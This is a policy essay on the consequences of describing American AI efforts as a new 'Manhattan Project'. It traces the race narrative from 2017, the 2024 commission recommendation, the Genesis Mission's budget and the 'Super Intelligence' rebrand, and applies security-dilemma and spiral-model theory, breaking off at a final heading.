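# Calling AI a "Manhattan Project": how crash-program language affects rivals, espionage and politics at home

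## What a crash program is and why its public label might matter

The Manhattan Project was the program in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024, American commissions, officials and companies have borrowed its name for work on artificial intelligence (AI). In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race toward and obtain advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, treats this recommendation as one example of a nuclear comparison that now appears throughout American discussion of AI. The Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to the web page for Angry Planet's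 podcast episode *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site opens with the statement that America is in a race and intends to win it.

Officials now use the Manhattan Project's name because everybody knows it, but the managers of the original project went to great lengths to avoid this kind of attention. An early proposed name was the "Laboratory for the Development of Substitute Materials". General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, worried that this revealed too much. According to the Nuclear Museum, he preferred "Manhattan Engineer District", after the location of the headquarters. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the wartime Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission or anything equivalent. The Nuclear Museum credits him with overseeing the secrecy until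 the bombing of Hiroshima.

That reversal raises the practical question of whether a government that builds something powerful changes anything more by announcing it as a new Manhattan Project.

### The original project

In 1939, scientists who feared a German bomb began urging the United States to speed up atomic research. President Franklin Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers built a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The project ran from 1942 to 1946, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The first estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million. More than four fifths of the money went to the plants that made the explosive material. The project's scientists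 tested a bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan.

Large budgets alone do not explain why people still cite the Manhattan Project. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress, compares the bomb project and the moon landings with federal energy research. In 2008 dollars, energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years and the bomb $22 billion over five. Yet the bomb project took 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, while energy research never took more than about 0.1%. Stine also found that the bomb's builders were responding to a military threat, had one clear goal, and had the government as their only customer. Energy research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its products had to succeed in a market.

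The speed came from decisions as well as money. In 1942 the project's scientific committee could not tell which of five methods of producing bomb material would work, so it recommended pursuing all five at once. Groves held that the war required scientists to go from laboratory research to production in record time, and OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, acknowledges that this could mean cutting short the usual scientific caution. He also had unusually little oversight. The Secretary of War discouraged questions from members of Congress, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about.

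A crash program is a national effort that concentrates money, people and authority on one technical goal under a deadline. Crash-program language is public wording that presents work as such an effort. Either can exist without the other. Groves ran the original Manhattan Project as a crash program and kept it secret. In January 2009, a member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, which had little of a crash program beyond the name. Instead of a single goal, it covered cheaper alternative vehicles, efficient buildings, biofuel, nuclear waste and fusion. The House voted it down as an amendment that June.

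AI only partly fits the definition. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the main actors, intellectual property and investment are private, with companies competing for a market. Most customers are private too. AI is also a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, whereas an atomic bomb is one kind of weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, lists this among the standard objections to the comparison, along with the difficulty of detecting AI work from outside. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because the ways it fails can be instructive.

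### The vocabulary of AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though some writers require it to match them in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at most cognitive tasks. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which computers adjust step by step during training until the model's output is good. Anyone who copies the file has the model and needs only suitable computers to run it. Distillation is a slower way to get a similar result. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them, which can transfer much of the strong model's ability without anyone copying its weights.

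Espionage can save a rival more of the work in AI than it did with the bomb. When a spy carried a bomb design out of Los Alamos, his government still had to build its own equivalent of Oak Ridge or Hanford. A thief who copies model weights skips the training run, and a company that uses distillation may need only access to a public product.

The word "superintelligence" has recently become more ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order attaches the new term to the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward human-defined objectives. Under that definition, a race for Super Intelligence could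 be a race to sell ordinary software. But an engineer at a frontier lab, or an analyst in Beijing who learned the term from the technical literature, could think it means an attempt to build machines that outthink everyone.

### When money can buy the result

A crash program makes sense only at a certain stage of a science. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI had reached that stage. They began by imagining that the United States had spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932. It would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into pieces, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosive charges, that teams of engineers could work on at the same time.

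Levin and Maas describe this change as growth in the problem's "surface area", meaning how many people and how much money it can usefully absorb at once. Progress on a problem with little surface area depends on a few insights that have to come in order. They call a field "on the runway" when the area is large enough that a project of Manhattan size could finish the job within several years. At that point researchers know the path and mainly lack money and effort. They call the state-funded rush that follows a "sprint".

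Levin and Maas suggest looking for several signs of the runway. Researchers would have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. They could estimate how much performance improves with a given increase in computing power, data or training time. Progress would depend more on things money can buy, such as hardware, than on hiring geniuses, and there would be several ways around each obstacle and quick feedback on what worked. Levin and Maas also propose watching how well-informed organizations behave. A lab that suddenly seeks vastly more funding has probably found a way to use it. A government that adopts a nationalistic AI policy, or makes large, opaque investments in private partnerships, may believe that the runway now exists.

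As a benchmark for a sprint, they used the 0.4% of GDP spent on each of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at their peaks. For the United States in 2020, that came to roughly $80 billion a year, which they considered effectively out of the private sector's reach. They judged that AI had most likely not yet reached the runway, partly because no lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. That evidence no longer holds. By 2024, Poneman described a private sector "already mobilizing massive resources", and by their reasoning such a change in behavior suggests that money now buys progress. It also means that a sprint can take place largely in company laboratories, with state support.

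Governments can start a crash program too early. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like what researchers now call AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed that a crash program could already achieve this. They add that even if nine out of ten such programs start too early, the tenth still matters.

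Taken literally, calling AI work a new Manhattan Project implies that the technical path is clear and that a determined state can now buy the outcome. A rival who believes this has a reason to hurry. But the claim may be wrong, or the speaker may mean only that AI is important.

### From a statement to a response

The suspicion that crash-program language is dangerous depends on four steps: someone makes a statement, an audience hears it, the audience draws a conclusion about what the speaker's country is doing or intends to do, and the audience then acts differently than it otherwise would have. If any step fails, even an alarming statement has no effect.

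A statement usually reaches several audiences. A cabinet secretary who talks about winning a race may have Congress and its budget in mind, but foreign ministries, intelligence services, investors and the labs' own staff also listen. Chinese readers, for example, could find the official American comparison with the Manhattan Project in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the business and technology site Huxiu. Its headline calls the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program, the Manhattan of the AI age. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the program, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The Huxiu article establishes the second link for one statement and one group of readers, but leaves the other two links open.

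Writers on the subject worry about three effects in particular.

Publicly labeling a project as decisive may show a rival's intelligence service where to look, or persuade the rival's leaders to consider a preventive attack before the project yields an advantage. The wartime record suggests that silence offers only limited protection. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project although nobody had announced it, and *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations, based on the project's declassified official history. AI models already attract spies, so the label would add to espionage only if it attracted more of them.

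A crash-program label might strengthen the belief that states are in an arms race, a contest in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because so much of AI is civilian, but leaders may still believe in a race. Levin and Maas show how that belief could reinforce itself. A government that thinks AGI is within reach of a sprint may reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and start at once, even if it never wanted AGI for domination and is unsure of the science. The belief can have this effect even if it is false and the rival has said nothing to prompt it. American leaders built their bomb partly out of fear of a German one. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Adolf Hitler had decided against a sprint in June 1942, after advisers told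 him that a bomb would take three to four years.

**Security control at home.** Securitization is political scientists' term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The Manhattan Project offers a precedent for such measures, including need-to-know rules and very little disclosure to Congress. Some outlived the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved atomic energy from Army to civilian control, but Quist's *Security Classification of Information* also describes it as the first American statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. Levin and Maas expected an AI sprint to bring changes in immigration, intellectual property and export rules that could disrupt research in companies and universities.

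### What would count as evidence

A government that spends heavily on AI will usually praise the effort in the same week, so it is hard to tell whether a rival is reacting to the spending or to the praise. Three tests help to distinguish the two.

If crash-program language provoked a rival's response, the rival must have decided on that response after the language appeared. That decision can be hard to date for spying, because the public learns of an operation when someone catches it, perhaps years after someone ordered it. Timing can also show influence in the opposite direction, when an American official invokes the Manhattan Project because of something a rival has already done.

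A response is evidence of the label's effect only if new models, chips or spending don't explain it equally well. The clearest cases are therefore statements with no new capabilities or spending behind them. The commission's 2024 proposal was a recommendation and created no program, so a change in Chinese behavior in response to the proposal itself, at a time when American capabilities and budgets had not moved much, would be considerable evidence that the label matters. A wave of theft after the release of a much stronger model would be little evidence of this, even if the release came with talk of a race.

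If the label matters, rivals should react less strongly to projects described in modest terms. When a rival reacts the same way to a project its sponsors call "research infrastructure" and to one of similar size that they call a Manhattan Project, the label isn't affecting its response. The projects must be similar in size because officials use their grandest language for their largest projects, and few pairs of AI programs are similar enough to compare.

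## How governments, commissions and companies have described AI projects

American politicians and executives had called AI a race for about seven years before an official body proposed a Manhattan Project for it. Calling AI a race means claiming that a rival wants the same prize, and proposing a Manhattan Project adds the claim that the state should organize and pay for the effort. Most American statements since 2017 make only the first claim.

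### The race story before 2024

The story of an AI race began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws mostly on a paper about how technology companies have used the race story, which its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

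In the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. An official came to regard the warning as just "a sales pitch". In 2026, Transformer found that the Chinese government had still made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need.

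In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions in AI when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, gave the story official standing. Its report warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. These were ordinary policy measures, and the government adopted some of them without any talk of a Manhattan Project. The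 Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips.

Both Republicans and Democrats have described AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including a House Republican's statement that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

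Biden's officials seem to have been blunter in private. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China. According to their account, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and job losses but ranked all of these below staying ahead. This is the reporters' summary, so it is better evidence of the officials' priorities than of their language.

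*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked fast, lightly regulated development to American values, and that several senators then made the same link. Speakers described China both as a competitor that might overtake the United States and as an example of state control that Congress should not copy. Both descriptions were used to argue for less regulation. The study analyzes themes without counting them, so it can't show how common this argument was.

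Talk of a race does not seem to have dominated coverage of AI in the 2010s. *Mainframes*, a 2020 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 4,000 English-language articles and found that the number presenting AI as a competition was growing, while their share of all articles about AI was falling. The brief came out before ChatGPT and before anyone in Washington was proposing a national AGI program.

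### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, "Situational Awareness", arguing that AI would decide which states dominate. He expected China's leaders to grasp the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival" depended on the outcome. To stay ahead, he wanted the United States to build data centers and power supply on a trillion-dollar scale. A chapter titled "The Project" predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Soon afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in promoting his predictions, but it also suggests that he believes them, since it loses money if he is wrong.

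Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the idea a formal recommendation. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 annual report, first recommends that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, then names two specific actions.

First, Congress would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Second, the Secretary of Defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the government's two priority ratings for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so the rating could put a data center ahead of other customers waiting for the same chips or electrical equipment.

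The commissioners named no sum, no deadline and no agency to run the program. They also left its goal unclear. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. A reader could take the recommendation as a plan either to buy capable software quickly or to build something smarter than any person.

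In an early 2025 interview with Axios, two commissioners explained what they had meant. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry too. Companies such as DuPont did build and run plants for the Manhattan Project, but they worked under the Army, which set the goal, owned the plants and enforced secrecy. Kuiken wanted the contracts and the urgency, and said nothing about putting AI labs under military command.

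Critics questioned whether China was racing for AGI. In November 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The chapter's key findings give this criticism some support. They put the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and describe China's record in AI as mixed. They mention government-led Chinese efforts to develop advanced models but no Chinese AGI program.

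Kuiken argued that waiting for such evidence would be a mistake. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and not to count on the intelligence community to warn them. This argument justifies a program as insurance, without showing that a rival has one, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, similarly said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch".

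The explanation reached fewer people than the label did. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the panel wanted a modern Manhattan Project, modeled on the secret wartime "crash project", to develop AI surpassing anything China had created. That description did not mention contracting authority. A foreign analyst who read the newspaper but missed the interview would think the Commission had proposed something closer to General Groves's program than its members say they intended.

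### Companies and the meaning of winning

Company leaders have rarely asked for a state project since then. They more often say that private firms will win a contest between countries if the government helps.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while limiting rivals' access to the necessary chips. The group would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in exchange for moving toward liberal democracy. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. Transformer notes that Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research organization that advises the government. The plan doesn't use crash-program language, but it is more explicit than most Manhattan Project comparisons about how the advantage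 would be used, and a cautious Chinese reader might find it more threatening.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a QR code linking to a letter with a five-point plan. The government was already a Scale customer, as the company had received a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

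OpenAI's 2025 comments on the administration's planned AI strategy also emphasized rivalry with China, which the company mentioned more than 30 times and invoked in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI "Manhattan Project 2". At the time, the phrase described work that companies were already doing. The president did not order a national program to match it until November.

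The administration's main AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan, came out in July 2025. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes the Action Plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. They include removing regulatory barriers, approving building projects faster and buying more AI for the government. Although the administration describes the plan as a race, its actions are spread over the whole economy, which makes it an industrial policy.

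The meaning of winning also changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. Some of Biden's advisers thought the first country to reach AGI might gain a lasting advantage, so denying China the chips to build it made sense to them. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to an effective Chinese chip industry. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed and called export controls misguided.

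These races have different goals. A country can win Sacks's race by selling to its rival, while someone who expects AGI soon may think that selling to the rival would lose the race. Both groups use the same word, so an audience in Beijing cannot tell from the word alone which race an American official means, and can learn more from officials' decisions about chip exports.

### The Genesis Mission's words and money

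The Genesis Mission is the first federal AI program that a president has launched with an explicit comparison to the Manhattan Project. Trump signed the executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on November 24, 2025. It opens by describing a race for global technology dominance in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

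Trump ordered a shared platform for using AI in science. The Energy Department would connect its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and AI tools so that researchers could train models on scientific data, test hypotheses and automate experiments. He gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. It had 90 days to identify available computing resources and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. Within 270 days, it had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

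The order contains no budget. Only Congress can appropriate money, and the order repeatedly makes the work "subject to available appropriations". It also directs officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, in contrast to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Some parts do resemble the wartime program, such as the vetting of outside users and compliance with classification and export rules. But the order starts with at least twenty challenges instead of a crash program's single goal, and none of them is to build AGI.

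In *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), published on the day of the launch, Wright compared the call on scientists to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, while Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, called its platform "a scientific instrument for the ages". A foreign reader could accurately quote either description. The department also planned to use AI to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, and Brandon Williams, who heads the nuclear weapons agency, promised an "unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries".

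A year later, the program had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and the number of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project applies AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. Another aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. The department also brought a supercomputer called Lux online at Oak Ridge.

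The money is harder to add up because the published figures mix requests, awards and donated services. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) covers the state of the budget that November, and *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) covers the October awards.

| Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
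| $1.2 billion | White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, which both chambers of Congress rejected | Wilkinson |
| About $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis-related work at three Energy Department offices in a Senate committee's draft, which Congress had not passed | Wilkinson |
| $293 million | Energy Department funding call in March 2026, which drew more than 5,000 submissions | Department of Energy |
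| $159 million | Phase II project awards in October 2026, announced with $96 million for early-career researchers | Graham |
| Over $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Wilkinson |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other services from industry partners | Wilkinson |

Levin and Maas put an effort of Manhattan size at roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. Even if the agencies spent their entire $5 billion in a single year, that would be about a sixteenth as much. Gil told Wilkinson that a shortage of funding limited the program's impact. He called Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", consistent with its aim of doubling the productivity of American science within ten years. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputes reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

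The comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore greatly overstated the program. An analyst who judged American intentions by Genesis's budget would see a large science program whose director was still asking Congress for money, but would miss most American AI development, because companies rather than the Energy Department build the country's strongest models.

### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had suggested the name about a week earlier at the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior"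 intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

Agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, though existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one now in law.

Nothing in this account suggests that the government had built, or decided to build, superintelligence in the technical sense. The order came in a fairly cooperative week. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that it followed a White House summit with technology executives. The same day, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia joined a voluntary safety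 agreement. The article adds that Washington and Beijing had agreed three days earlier to set up a formal dialogue on AI. It also reports a Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, complaining that new terminology would not fix AI's economic problems.

The order also changed how the government describes Genesis. Trump launched the program in November 2025 to apply "artificial intelligence" to science. The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet describes the order that launched it as an effort to harness Super Intelligence and calls Lux the department's first "SI supercomputer". The White House site now calls Genesis the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science initiative". The program did not become more ambitious, so this is a rare case of a much stronger label on nearly the same project. Researchers could look for the effect of the words alone by comparing foreign descriptions of Genesis from before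 and after September 2026, although American models also improved over that period.

### Modest descriptions

Economists often call AI a general-purpose technology, and Chinese planners describe it in much the same way. Transformer cites an article in the state newspaper People's Daily where China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest AI strategy, focuses on spreading applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore ways to develop it. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like an endpoint.

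"A CERN for AI" is another modest description, after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Researchers and politicians who want shared public facilities tend to use it. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the phrase for a plan to build very large AI computing centers with a €20 billion fund. That is several times what American agencies have committed to Genesis, so a modest name does not necessarily mean a small project. The name does suggest more open access, since CERN publishes its results instead of keeping them from other countries as the Manhattan Project did.

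Speakers usually choose a description that suits their audience. Gil's "scientific instrument" is aimed at researchers who might use the platform, while Wright's wartime comparison is aimed at the public and Congress. Laboratories have reason to prefer Gil's description because they need to work with foreign collaborators and publish openly.

### Who spread the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. In his view, the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

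According to a history in Transformer, companies invoked the AI race when they wanted lighter regulation or contracts, as Scale AI and the defense software firm Palantir did. The article also describes a separate group around Schmidt, CSET and RAND that promoted within the Biden administration the idea of a decisive lead in AGI. One of the group's funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is also Transformer's main funder, so the article includes its own backer in its criticism.

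Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, however, is about a government-led race to superintelligence. China certainly competes in AI. Its 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership, and the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. The USCC chapter cites China's long record of state programs for strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb it tested in 1964. But there is much less public evidence of a government-led sprint for superintelligence, and his case depends on that difference. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, which he wrote with Heeks, reviewed academic and policy writing on a related narrative and likewise found numerous ways to challenge it.

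The history does not prove that the companies were insincere. Anthropic cites the race to argue for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology abroad. Each position suits the company that holds it, but both companies could still believe what they say. Transformer accepts that some who tell the race story have legitimate concerns. Its strongest evidence shows who repeated the story and what they were asking for at the time.

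## What a rival state can infer from a public label

A Chinese analyst who reads that AI is America's next Manhattan Project can't tell from the phrase alone what the American government intends to do. Energy Secretary Wright used it for work that companies were already doing, and the U.S.-China Commission used it for contracting authority. Political scientists have long studied how governments guess at each other's intentions, mostly with Cold War cases. Some of their work suggests that threatening words can frighten a rival even when the speaker wants only safety, while other work suggests that a careful rival should mostly ignore words because anyone can say them.

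### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states have few such harmless measures. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so Germans had grounds to fear it whatever the British intended.

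A state fears a rival more when it can't tell the rival's civilian technology from its military technology. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) argues that the difficulty of telling them apart depends on politics as well as engineering. It is greater when private firms answer to the state, or when civilian and military industry are closely tied. Kot's evidence concerns American fears of China. As Washington came to see Chinese firms as linked to the army, it went from trying to block only military buyers to restricting advanced technology for all of China.

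If the same reasoning works in the other direction, the Manhattan Project label could do harm by implying that private AI labs work for the state. A Chinese official who believes this has less reason to treat an American chatbot as a commercial product. Kot studied a single case and did not test whether the reasoning works in the other direction.

Jervis also explains how words alone could make matters worse. He uses the stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, so each stays only if he expects the others to stay. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to think he will leave, and so more likely to leave themselves. A government that says it must race because its rival will race voices the same kind of doubt. The rival can infer that Washington does not expect restraint, though it learns nothing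 about American laboratories.

How dangerous this is depends on how much a state would lose by wrongly trusting a rival. Jervis's example is the American dispute over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates said that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who expect to survive a rival's lead can wait and see, but people who expect catastrophe have to act on the first ambiguous sign. American speakers who describe a lead in AI as decisive and permanent encourage rivals to expect catastrophe if they fall behind.

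### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways governments misjudge the effect of firmness. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The “Spiral Model” vs. the “Deterrence Model”* compares them. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another and expects better behavior, but the other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first concludes that it was too mild and threatens more, and two states with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state mistakenly makes concessions to an ambitious rival, which takes them for weakness, demands more, and may ignore later sincere warnings.

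The spiral and deterrence models predict opposite effects from crash-program language. Under the spiral model, American talk of a Manhattan Project would lead China to spend more on advanced AI and keep more of it secret, which Americans would take as proof that a race was under way. The change would be largest if Chinese leaders had been content to spread AI through industry. Under the deterrence model, the same talk would discourage leaders who had hoped to overtake an inattentive United States, and modest descriptions would encourage them.

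The more believable prediction depends on the rival. According to the handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is testing whether others have noticed. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, or when it can use what it gains to take more. China is strong, and a lead in AI might help a country extend that lead, so both conditions favor firmness. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, China has little such ambition for firm language to restrain.

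Crash-program language is also a poor deterrent because it doesn't specify what the rival should stop doing. A deterrent threat is conditional on the rival's behavior. If a state declares "We are in a race and will win," its rival cannot avoid that outcome by behaving well. Amodei's entente, which offers authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they liberalize, is closer to a deterrent because it is conditional.

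*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that the labs' talk of competition could feed a spiral, because Chinese leaders hear it even though it is directed at Washington. If they believed the losers would face permanent subjugation, they would have good reason to catch up by any available means. Werner thinks the groups promoting competition expect a decisive American lead to bring China peaceably to the negotiating table. The MIT handout lists this kind of expectation as one explanation for spirals, since states usually resist a stronger side rather than give in to it.

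Werner's logic is stronger than her evidence. She describes several Chinese countermeasures, including limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. But these measures followed American controls on chip exports, and a state that can no longer buy advanced chips has reason to build its own chip industry regardless of how anyone describes the competition.

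Governments can also misread the reaction to their own words. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show that a government sure of its own innocence takes another's alarm as proof of guilt. An American official who assumes everyone knows that "Manhattan Project" just means "urgent" could make the same mistake about a Chinese protest. Jervis also describes British leaders making the opposite mistake when they treated Hitler as a ruler with limited grievances.

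Some spirals can occur without any misunderstanding. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model, since states that want only security can still end up competing. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals by their causes because they have different solutions. Better wording might help if China has misunderstood American aims, but it would help much less if each government correctly sees that the other's AI could be used against it.

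### Cheap talk and costly signals

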